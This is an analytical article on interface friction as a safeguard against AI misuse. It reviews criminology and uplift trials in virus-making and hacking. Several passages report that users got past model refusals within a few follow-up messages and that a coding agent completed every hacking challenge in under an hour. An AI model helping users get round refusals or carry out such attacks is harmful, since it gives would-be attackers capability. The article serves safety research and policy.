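# Interface friction as a safeguard against misuse of AI systems

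## What interface friction is and whom it is meant to stop

Interface friction is any step, delay, cost or skill requirement that makes a person less likely to do something they want to do with software, but that they can overcome. Examples include a form to fill in, a waiting period, a fee, and a program that only works for people who can type commands. Friction matters to AI safety because companies sell the public access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few customers will try to use them for fraud, for breaking into computers or for making weapons. The best-known safeguard is to train the model to refuse such requests. Friction is a more modest safeguard, in which the provider leaves the capability in place but makes it harder to reach, hoping that people with bad intentions and little skill will give up.

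Unlike friction, a refusal gives the user nothing to complete or wait out. The model, or a filter that screens its traffic, declines to answer a request, and the user can only rephrase or leave. Someone also has to decide in advance which requests should be refused, whereas a fee or a waiting period can apply before anyone has judged what the user is asking.

Outright denial of access goes further than friction by closing the route, as when the provider bans the account, stays out of the country, or never releases the model. The textbook *Crime Prevention* makes the same distinction for everyday measures such as cutting the number of places where people may smoke or tightening credit checks. These measures don't make the behaviour impossible or change what people want, but they rest on the belief that people will do less of it. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) ranks activities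 on a scale from automatic, through legal and heavily advertised, to actively illegal. Friction belongs to a middle step, where a thing is available and mostly safe to get "but we make it annoying".

Unintended difficulty is the hardest of these to distinguish from friction, because users experience both the same way. A research team may publish a model with poor instructions because it ran out of time. The poor instructions can hold back novices as effectively as any deliberate barrier, but nobody has decided to keep them, and the next product update may remove them without anyone checking what they prevented. Mowshowitz uses the building term "load bearing" for obstacles that a system quietly depends on. His example is the job application. Applying used to be tedious, which kept applications few enough for employers to read. AI then removed the tedium, and employers received more applications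 than they could handle. Once a provider notices that an accidental obstacle is preventing harm and chooses to keep it, the obstacle counts as friction in the sense used here.

In research on decision-making, "friction" also means a pause that makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, say that they do not mean usability barriers.

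### One user, five places

Suppose a woman wants a model's help finding security holes in a shop's website. At the start, the provider cannot tell whether the shop hired her to look for them or she is planning to rob its customers.

She meets the first friction at sign-up. Entering an email address takes her a minute. Providing a phone number or a payment card takes more effort and also ties the account to something traceable. The provider may go as far as vetted access, giving fuller capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose it has checked. To qualify, she might have to send in an identity document or name an employer, and then wait.

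Next, the user types her question and sees a warning, a box she must tick, or a field where she must state what the work is for. She can get past any of these in seconds, whether or not she is honest.

If the model answers, how much the answer helps her depends on the features the provider offers. An ordinary chat window returns text. She has to understand it, run the commands on her own machine, work out why they failed and copy the error messages back into the chat. An agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions by itself, does this work for her. A provider that offers the chat window but not the agent therefore still requires her to have some skill, even though both use the same model.

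The fourth place to add friction is volume, which providers can limit by capping the number of messages per hour or charging for each one. A cap hardly affects somebody examining one website but considerably slows somebody examining ten thousand.

The last place is the software around the model. Many providers sell an API, which lets programs use a model without a person typing in a chat window. With an API our user could build her own agent, but she would have to write the program or find someone who had, and often someone has. A wrapper is software that puts an easy interface on a tool that was hard to use, and it can replace a week of programming with a download. She might also use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The provider's sign-up page, warnings and caps would no longer apply, because the model would run on a computer she controls. She would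 still have to find suitable hardware and get everything to work, but wrappers make that easier too.

### Four kinds of misuser

Whether interface friction stops someone from misusing a model depends on who they are. Criminologists have considered the same problem for burglars and drunk drivers. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, describe three ideal types of offender. The predator has already decided to offend and is looking for the easiest way. The mundane offender is mostly law-abiding but commits small offenses when an excuse is at hand. The provoked offender had no plan to offend until circumstances prompted one. These types differ in how ready they are to do wrong. AI misuse requires a second dimension, skill and resources, because a model might make up for a lack of skill. Together, the two dimensions suggest four types of user, though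 these are simplifications and real people move between them.

The impulsive misuser acts on a mood, without a plan. For example, he has quarrelled with a colleague and wants a humiliating fake picture of her tonight, but by tomorrow he may not want it. Almost any pause might stop him, and so might a reminder that the act is wrong, because he still has scruples.

Much of the argument over friction concerns the motivated novice, who wants to cause harm and will work at it for weeks. This person lacks training in the field where the harm would be done, whatever their other skills. A good programmer trying to make a toxin is a novice, and so is a biologist trying to break into a bank's network. The motivated novice is different from the beginner whom Cornish and Clarke describe as weakly motivated and "easily dissuaded". A warning or a day's wait is a minor obstacle for someone this patient,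 but a skill requirement might be a serious one, provided the model does not itself supply the skill.

The skilled criminal already earns a living from fraud or intrusion and accepts friction as part of the work. This is close to the type Cornish and Clarke call the predator, who has enough knowledge and experience to keep risk and effort down. They expected measures that raise effort to work on both novices and professionals, but hoped only to reduce professionals' offenses, not eliminate them. A provider can similarly hope to slow skilled criminals down, cut their profits, and limit the size of their campaigns.

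The state team has salaries, time, its own computers and, if it needs them, convincing false identities. The steps and fees that a consumer product can impose barely burden it. If friction matters here at all, it is probably because a sign-up check or a payment leaves a record that an investigator can later follow.

### Two traditions that disagree

The advice to make bad acts more laborious comes from situational crime prevention, a school of criminology that developed in the British Home Office in the 1970s. Researchers there had studied institutions for young offenders and found that whether a boy ran away depended more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, drew the general lesson that the way to prevent crime is to study the setting of one specific kind of crime and change it so that the crime becomes harder,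 riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. He insists that the kind of crime be defined narrowly. In one British city, for example, burglars after cash and jewellery worked on foot in old streets near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs, and the two needed different remedies. By the same reasoning, friction that hampers mass-produced scam emails may do nothing to stop a would-be poisoner.

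Clarke listed sixteen techniques, which Cornish and Clarke later extended to twenty-five. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, reprinted the later list as *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*. Its first column, "Increase the Effort", begins with steering locks, anti-robbery screens and tamper-proof packaging. The technique closest to the AI case is controlling what Clarke calls facilitators, the tools that particular crimes need, such as cars, credit cards, weapons and telephones. For example, hustlers at the main bus terminal in Manhattan used the public pay phones to get illicit access to toll lines, a fraud worth millions of dollars. The operators kept the phones but reprogrammed them, and the fraud ended. A language model is broadly the same kind of facilitator, useful to nearly everyone and occasionally to criminals.

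Another source for the idea is Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), which is widely read among people who work on AI safety. Alexander describes getting past China's internet censorship from a café for free, which the authorities did not seem to mind. On Alexander's reading, a small nuisance is enough to discourage casual exploration, and the people who take the trouble already distrust the government. Shops rely on the same effect when they sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate, knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. *Trivial Inconvenience*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that carries the post, defines such obstacles as easy to counteract but disproportionate in their effect on people's decisions. Alexander knows of no single psychological theory that explains the effect, and offers loss aversion and weak willpower as guesses.

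His examples are an awkward fit for AI misuse, because the people who give up are curious citizens and forgetful shoppers. The obstacle stops people who are half-hearted, whether or not they mean harm, and lets the determined through.

Usable security, the study of why people fail to protect themselves with the tools they have, has by contrast treated difficulty as a defect since *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999). Whitten and Tygar gave twelve experienced email users the manuals and 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP 5.0, a well-regarded encryption program with an attractive interface. Only a third succeeded, and three sent the secret unprotected by mistake. Whitten and Tygar considered this a failure of the software. They defined security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they must perform, can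 work out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. They also warned designers that security is rarely people's main goal, so people will drop it when it becomes annoying.

The reverse of that definition is close to a specification for friction. A provider would want a would-be poisoner to be confused about the next task, make mistakes and give up in frustration. The PGP result seems encouraging for providers, since most of the educated adults in the study failed despite having a manual and a friendly interface. But the study had only twelve participants. They had an hour and a half to work with a secret that belonged to an imaginary election campaign, whereas a motivated novice has weeks to pursue a goal of his own.

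The two schools agree that small difficulties change what people do. But one pictures a user to protect and the other a user to stop, and an AI provider serves both through the same interface. Clarke knew this problem from buildings, where the failures he described included heavy doors with electronic card keys that shut elderly residents in, and entry systems that tenants defeated by propping the door open.

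### Selectivity and displacement

Friction must therefore meet two conditions to count as a safeguard. The first is that it stops a larger share of misusers than of legitimate users. Selectivity measures this as the share of misusers a friction stops divided by the share of legitimate users it stops. For example, if a hypothetical service has a million users, including a thousand misusers, and a new phone check turns away 30 percent of the misusers and 10 percent of the legitimate users, the check's selectivity is 3. It turns away 300 misusers and 99,900 legitimate users, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 300 would have done and what the legitimate users lost. Selectivity doesn't reflect scale, since a check that stopped 3 percent of misusers and 1 percent of legitimate users would also score 3. It also doesn't account for how dangerous each misuser is, so stopping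 300 impulsive pranksters gives the same figure as stopping 300 capable poisoners.

A value below 1 means that the friction drives off legitimate users faster than misusers and leaves the service with a worse mix than before. This can easily happen when the friction is only a nuisance, if misusers want the result badly and ordinary customers are only mildly curious. Friction is more likely to work when it asks for something that honest users already have. West Germany's motorcycle helmet law is an example, though it was not designed to prevent theft. Owners already had helmets, but opportunistic thieves usually did not, and any police officer could see that they were riding without one. As enforcement tightened between 1980 and 1986, motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000, according to figures that Clarke reproduces.

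The second condition is that the people a friction stops do not simply go elsewhere. Criminologists call such a shift displacement. Offenders may change the target, time, place, method or type of crime. In AI misuse, displacement means that blocked users move to another tool, method or provider. In the article *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) reported the common view that physical barriers only suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. In 1997 he cited a review of 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and none found that all the crime had moved. Such reviews can miss displaced crime if it takes a form that nobody was counting. Clarke's explanation for the result was that an offender who meets an obstacle looks at the alternatives and, if they are poor, may settle for less crime or none. The German motorcycle thieves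 could have turned to cars and bicycles, yet car thefts rose by only a few thousand and bicycle thefts ended the period lower than they began.

The effect of friction therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives are, and steering locks show how much that can depend on how widely a safeguard is applied. Britain required the locks only on new cars. Thieves moved to older ones, stayed in practice, gradually learned to beat the locks and taught newcomers. West Germany required them on every car on the road, and theft dropped almost at once and stayed down. Clarke allows that the German locks may also have been better made, but he thinks it mattered that beginners there could no longer learn from experienced thieves. A single AI provider that adds friction is in a position like Britain's, because people can switch to rival services or open-weight models. The provider's position is worse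 in one way, since downloaded models don't wear out as old cars do. It is better in another, since an open-weight model may be weaker and take more work to set up, which could lead a novice to give up.

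## What novices can do with a chatbot: evidence from biology

How much harm friction could prevent from motivated novices depends on uplift, which means how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. If a novice gets no further with a chatbot than with a search engine, then charging a fee or imposing a waiting period for the chatbot prevents no harm, however many people it turns away.

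The internet is the right comparison because textbooks, research papers and instructional videos were online long before chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used this comparison in its early trials. Participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, some with basic internet access and others with Claude as well. Exam scores are a poor substitute for such trials. Leading models outscore specialists on several biology tests, but as the biochemist Batalis points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol may be no help to someone whose own experiment has failed.

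Most of the evidence on novices comes from two trials published in February 2026. Chatbots made little measurable difference to novices' work in a laboratory, but they more than tripled the share of questions that novices answered correctly at a computer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working alone on five tasks. Together the tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial does not cause disease.

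Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, had access to the internet and all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet, but Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of. All participants received four hours of training in using language models, but no biology teaching beyond safety rules. They got an objective for each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and an inventory that included items they did not need. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

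Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance easily explains a difference of that size, but the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this.

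Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies in that range, which runs from AI moderately reducing the chance of success to well over doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

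Suppose that 30 of every 100 novices would complete a task using only the internet. At the central estimate, about 43 would complete it with a chatbot. Friction that kept all 100 away from chatbots would stop about 13 of those 43, and the other 30 would still succeed. At the top of the interval it would stop 49, and at the bottom it would stop nobody.

The evidence that models helped is clearer for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. In growing cells, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Much of the help seems to have come at the start, when a beginner has to work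 out which approach to take and what to ask for. A motivated novice outside the trial is not limited to eight weeks of half-days, so partial progress in that time might matter more for him than it did for the trial's main result.

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how useful the models were, not how well safeguards work, and filters cannot explain the weak result. Active Site also supplied the building, equipment and materials, which someone planning an attack would have to find on their own.

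### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

A popular explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the trial's evidence supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a workbench sterile. If lack of practice holds novices back, a better model may not change much, and neither will interface friction. If bad advice from the models held them back, the protection against misuse may last only until the next release.

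Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND re-examined the records of a task that starts with design choices at a computer and ends with work at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that many participants failed because of their design choices rather than poor bench skills. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task. The participants' notebooks showed that many people had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not work, and another four chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

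This raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21 percent to as much as 41 percent. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since people who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Still, it is hard to argue that bench work was the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had already seen part of this problem when they found that people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were right no more often. Novices can rarely tell good advice from bad, and the models' advice sounded confident in either case.

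The researchers found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models had. The second finding may matter more for friction, because the need to phrase a question well is a skill requirement that no provider designed, and it appears to be fading. However, this test put old questions to new models and did not involve novices working in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future trials could find greater uplift.

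Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, argue that tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills. As evidence that many people have these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the US in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living things.

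In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor. But so few people passed the opening exercise, which tested whether they could measure small volumes accurately, that the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on after a day. Most of the graduates and contestants whom Jia and colleagues count also had teachers, and a lone misuser may not. Basic skills seem to delay a patient person by weeks rather than stop him. Completing several tasks in a row is harder. Only five of the 76 people without AI managed it, and the trial doesn't show how many of the rest would have succeeded with more time.

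### Biology without the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on biology tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"), with no laboratory work. "Dual-use" means that the knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with models or without.

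Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.4. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5 percent accuracy the odds are 5/95, or 0.053, and at 17 percent they are 17/83, or 0.205. The ratio of the two is about 3.9, and rounding in the percentages accounts for the difference from 4.16. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when most answers are wrong, but the two diverge as people improve. For somebody who already gets half the questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 means a rise to 81 percent, which is about 1.6 times the original accuracy.

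Even after this correction, the gain is far larger than the 1.42 from the laboratory, probably because a participant at a computer can hand in a model's answer almost unchanged, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out. The evidence from the computer study is also weaker than its main result suggests. The results on the written questions come from ten people, and some participants had tested language models before. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, including one on virology troubleshooting, where the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to 90.

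On one long virology task, models did not help. People without them scored 58 percent and people with them scored 53, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, and they suspect that this is why the models did not help. If so, chatbots help novices partly by finding the right source, and they help less when a novice already has it.

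### The elicitation gap

Many participants would have scored higher by copying the answers a model gave on its own. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models working alone scored 49 percent and novices using them scored 25. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, models alone scored 61 percent and novices with models scored 42. The difference between what a model can do alone and what a given user gets out of it is called the elicitation gap. This gap did not appear on every test. Novices with models did as well as the average model on questions about handling human pathogens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 28 percent, compared with 21 for the best model alone.

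Novices seem to lose points partly because they trust the models too little. Most tried to check the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more did better. Deferring was riskier in a laboratory, where the mid-2025 models were often wrong. Active Site's participants averaged 23 questions a day, but heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. Forty percent of the group never uploaded a picture, though a model could have examined one. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew surer that a model would have made a difference.

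This gap is an unintended difficulty, like a model's poor instructions, and a product update could remove it without making the underlying model more capable. Hong and colleagues suggest that guided prompting or augmented reality, which could overlay instructions on what a user sees, might make models more useful to beginners. Honest students would welcome both, but a provider that added them would also remove an obstacle whose protective value nobody has measured.

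### Did safeguards get in the way?

Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards. They write in their abstract that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" in obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards. In the body of the paper, the same figure refers to participants who gave "no indication of difficulty". This is a weaker claim because it doesn't imply that participants considered the matter and answered. They may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, or may never have asked for anything that a model would refuse.

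The researchers do not appear to have asked participants about safeguards. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph in response to questions about where they had got stuck, what they had used the models for and when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating. None of the listed questions mentions safeguards. Software that included a language model then labelled the responses, and it identified difficulty with jailbreaking, meaning getting round a model's refusals, in 10.4 percent of cases. The 89.6 percent figure is the share of cases that did not receive this label.

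The labels look unreliable. The label for a model's refusal appears for 22.1 percent of the control group, who had no model that could refuse them. The percentages for the group with models also match counts out of 77, though the entire study had only 57 participants, so the researchers may have been counting something other than people. When they ran four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the requests, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The data support only the narrower claim that most participants did not complain about safeguards in writing.

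Zhang and colleagues add that a plausible wrong answer can obstruct someone trying to misuse a chatbot more than a refusal does, because it wastes time that the person might otherwise spend looking elsewhere. The Active Site records suggest that this can happen, since volunteers there followed bad advice in the lab and lost weeks. But those volunteers were honest, and a provider that planted errors would mislead honest users in the same way.

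### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic also tests trained scientists and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents released with its new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. They had 16 hours and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet produced significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. None of the protocols would have worked, and the best had two critical failures.

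Anthropic also had the model do the task alone, as an agent with extra tools. Five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the trained biologists added nothing measurable to what the model could do without them. For this kind of paperwork, a novice who could start a well-built agent might do about as well as a biologist with a doctorate. But the novice would be worse at noticing the remaining mistakes and would still have to carry out the plan.

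By June 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them the defensive task of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams had done in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. In a separate trial, five teams drew up plans for a biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls these teams non-expert, even though each included a biologist with a doctorate.

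The two system cards seem to disagree about who benefits most. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview found that it "helps most where the user knows least", although one warned that people may miss a model's errors outside their own field. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that more expert users got more out of the model. Both findings can be true, because a beginner may gain more relative to where he started even if an expert gets further in the end. These trials cannot establish how a novice working alone would do with the same models, because none of them included one.

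Anthropic says it cannot tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats the model as if it could, and applies stricter safeguards. Outsiders have few ways to check such judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 critique of the tests on a later version, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace world-leading specialists. But it objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks.

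No comparable trial seems to have tested novices at the bench with 2026 models. RAND ran a trial of similar size between September 2025 and January 2026, but it concerned hacking (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, but took four people more than a year. Developers release new models every few months, so by the time a trial run this way reports its results, they will have replaced the models it tested.

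### Are novices the wrong people to worry about?

The Active Site result led some readers to argue for testing experts instead. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one commenter suggested that a trial could randomly assign about a hundred experts to even out differences in ability. One argument for focusing on experts is that they can recognise a bad suggestion, ask a precise follow-up question and get into a laboratory without arousing suspicion. An expert's plan might also work once a model has corrected its last two mistakes, while a novice's plan may still have ten left after the same help.

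The usual reply is that there are far more novices. The extra harm from a group depends on how many of its members try, multiplied by how much the model raises each one's chance of success. With invented figures, raising the chance from 5 to 10 percent for 200 malicious specialists adds ten successes, as does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 percent for 100,000 malicious novices. But the reply fails if a novice's chance stays at zero because the plan always contains a fatal mistake, and it is weaker if very few novices ever try. The trials cast some doubt on whether a novice's chance is zero, since some novices completed every core task without AI, though in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

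Friction hinders novices more than experts, whichever group is more dangerous. Experts can meet a skill requirement, and many could truthfully name an employer and a research purpose if a provider asked. Novices depend more on the interface to do the work for them. A provider that believes experts are more dangerous can still reasonably aim friction at novices, but it will need another safeguard against experts.

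None of these trials measures how many people would try. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84 percent of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Unpaid people might give up in the first week or never start. Easy access could increase the number who start, and friction could reduce it, without changing how well those who persist perform.

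## What novices can do with an agent: evidence from hacking

In the biology trials, a person still had to carry out whatever the chatbot advised. An agent can take over much more of the work in hacking, because nearly every step happens on a computer. This makes hacking a good place to test whether a change of interface can remove a skill requirement.

Attackers without much skill existed long before language models. Security professionals call them script kiddies because they run attack programs written by more skilled people, often without understanding them. What they could do depended on what others had published. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes AI as separating skill from ability, so that people can do things without knowing how.

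### Eight hours with a chatbot

RAND ran its hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Only half could use AI tools. They worked on capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. RAND built three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end.

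The AI group used leading 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Access to these models made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, despite having eight hours.

Novices with AI completed the easiest chain more often than novices without it, by 18 percentage points. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. RAND treats this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more, and a rough calculation shows why it is cautious. If novices made up half of each group, the comparison would involve about 40 people with AI and 40 without, giving a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The true gain for novices could then be anywhere from nothing to nearly 40 points.

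Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the chatbot taught them some basics or encouraged them enough to keep going. Active Site's volunteers also seemed to get most of their help at the start. This matters for friction because beginners are most likely to quit over a small obstacle in the first hour. RAND advises companies' security teams to keep patching known flaws and to prepare for attackers who may persist longer with AI's help.

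Half of RAND's participants with AI also had at least one request refused, and a fifth of the AI group needed three or more follow-up messages. A refusal that someone can get past in a few messages slows them down, much as a delay does. Refusals may have reduced the benefit that RAND measured, whereas the models in the Active Site trial ran without safety filters.

Ready-made code lies between advice and action, since the user doesn't have to write the program but still has to run it. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight small hacking tasks. The novices made 101 attempts in all, either with code that mid-2025 models had written or with only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers analysed the results task by task, a randomly chosen person with code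 had a 59 percent chance of outdoing a randomly chosen person without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 46 to 72 percent, so this analysis could not rule out that the code made no difference.

Weaker performers gained most from the code. Among people who had completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because people who score badly on a first measurement tend to do better on the next one whatever help they get. Still, the result is consistent with the difference RAND saw between novices and technical participants.

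### Under an hour with an agent

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They gave it plain instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total.

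They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. They add that some people without technical skills may still find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help with it. A script kiddie used to need a program from someone more skilled even to exploit a known flaw, but an agent can now write and run that program on demand.

RAND's own researchers, not novices, ran the agent in the follow-up. Even if their instructions were plain, they knew what a working installation looks like and could tell when a process was stuck. The challenges were also easier than a real attack in one respect, because nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

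### How much of the change came from the interface?

RAND doesn't say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the agent interface, and nobody can calculate it from the results because both changed at once. The trial tested 2025 models in a chat window, and the follow-up tested 2026 models as agents. RAND doesn't report testing the 2025 models as agents on these challenges, or giving novices the 2026 models in a chat window.

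Even with all four results, there might be no single answer. Suppose that the percentages of novices who finish a challenge were as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Chat window | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | 5 | 10 |
| 2026 models | 30 | 95 |

The total gain is 90 points. If the models improve first, they add 25 points and the agent then adds 65. If the agent comes first, it adds only 5 points and the better models then add 85. The interface accounts for either most of the gain or almost none of it, depending on the order, because each change adds far more when the other has already happened.

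The bottom-left figure matters most to a provider that has a 2026 model and is deciding whether to withhold the agent, because it measures how many novices would succeed with the same model in a chat window. If the figure is 30, withholding the agent stops about two thirds of those who would otherwise succeed. If it is 90, withholding the agent stops hardly anyone, and honest programmers lose a useful product.

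Other research at least shows that both changes matter. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack. The other imitates an industrial control system and requires a seven-step attack. All the models worked as agents, and with the same amount of computing each newer one got further than the last, so better models bring gains of their own. Progress also rose with the amount of computing, which an attacker can buy without learning anything. Each tenfold increase brought roughly the same further advance, and the researchers saw no sign of progress levelling off.

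The security company Forescout first examined whether someone with limited experience could find and exploit security flaws with the help of AI models answering in a chat. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes how Forescout later examined the same question with models working as agents. Forescout concluded that some public models had lowered the skill threshold, but false alarms were still common and only a few models managed the harder tasks. The models also had another year of development behind them, so, as with RAND, it is hard to separate the effect of the interface from that of changes in the models.

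Models have advanced since RAND's tests in April. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the warning followed AISI's finding that two models had solved its hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

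### People and agents on the same challenges

The closest thing to a test of the interface alone comes from a 24-hour student competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 of the 95 competitors, 22 of whom had little or no knowledge of the field. They could use a chat assistant that offered a range of models. At the same time, the researchers ran agents on the same 17 challenges. All the challenges were newly written so that no model could have seen the solutions.

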